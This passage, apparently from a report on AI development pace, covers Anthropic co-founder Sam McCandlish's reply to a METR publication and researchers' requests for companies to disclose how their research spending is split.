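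Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast its models are improving and where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

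Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like companies to release, including a breakdown of research spending between people, data, experiment compute and the chips that run AI agents. If Anthropic published that breakdown for 2025 and 2026, outsiders could check whether experiment compute grew faster than before, which Tadepalli's objection depends on.
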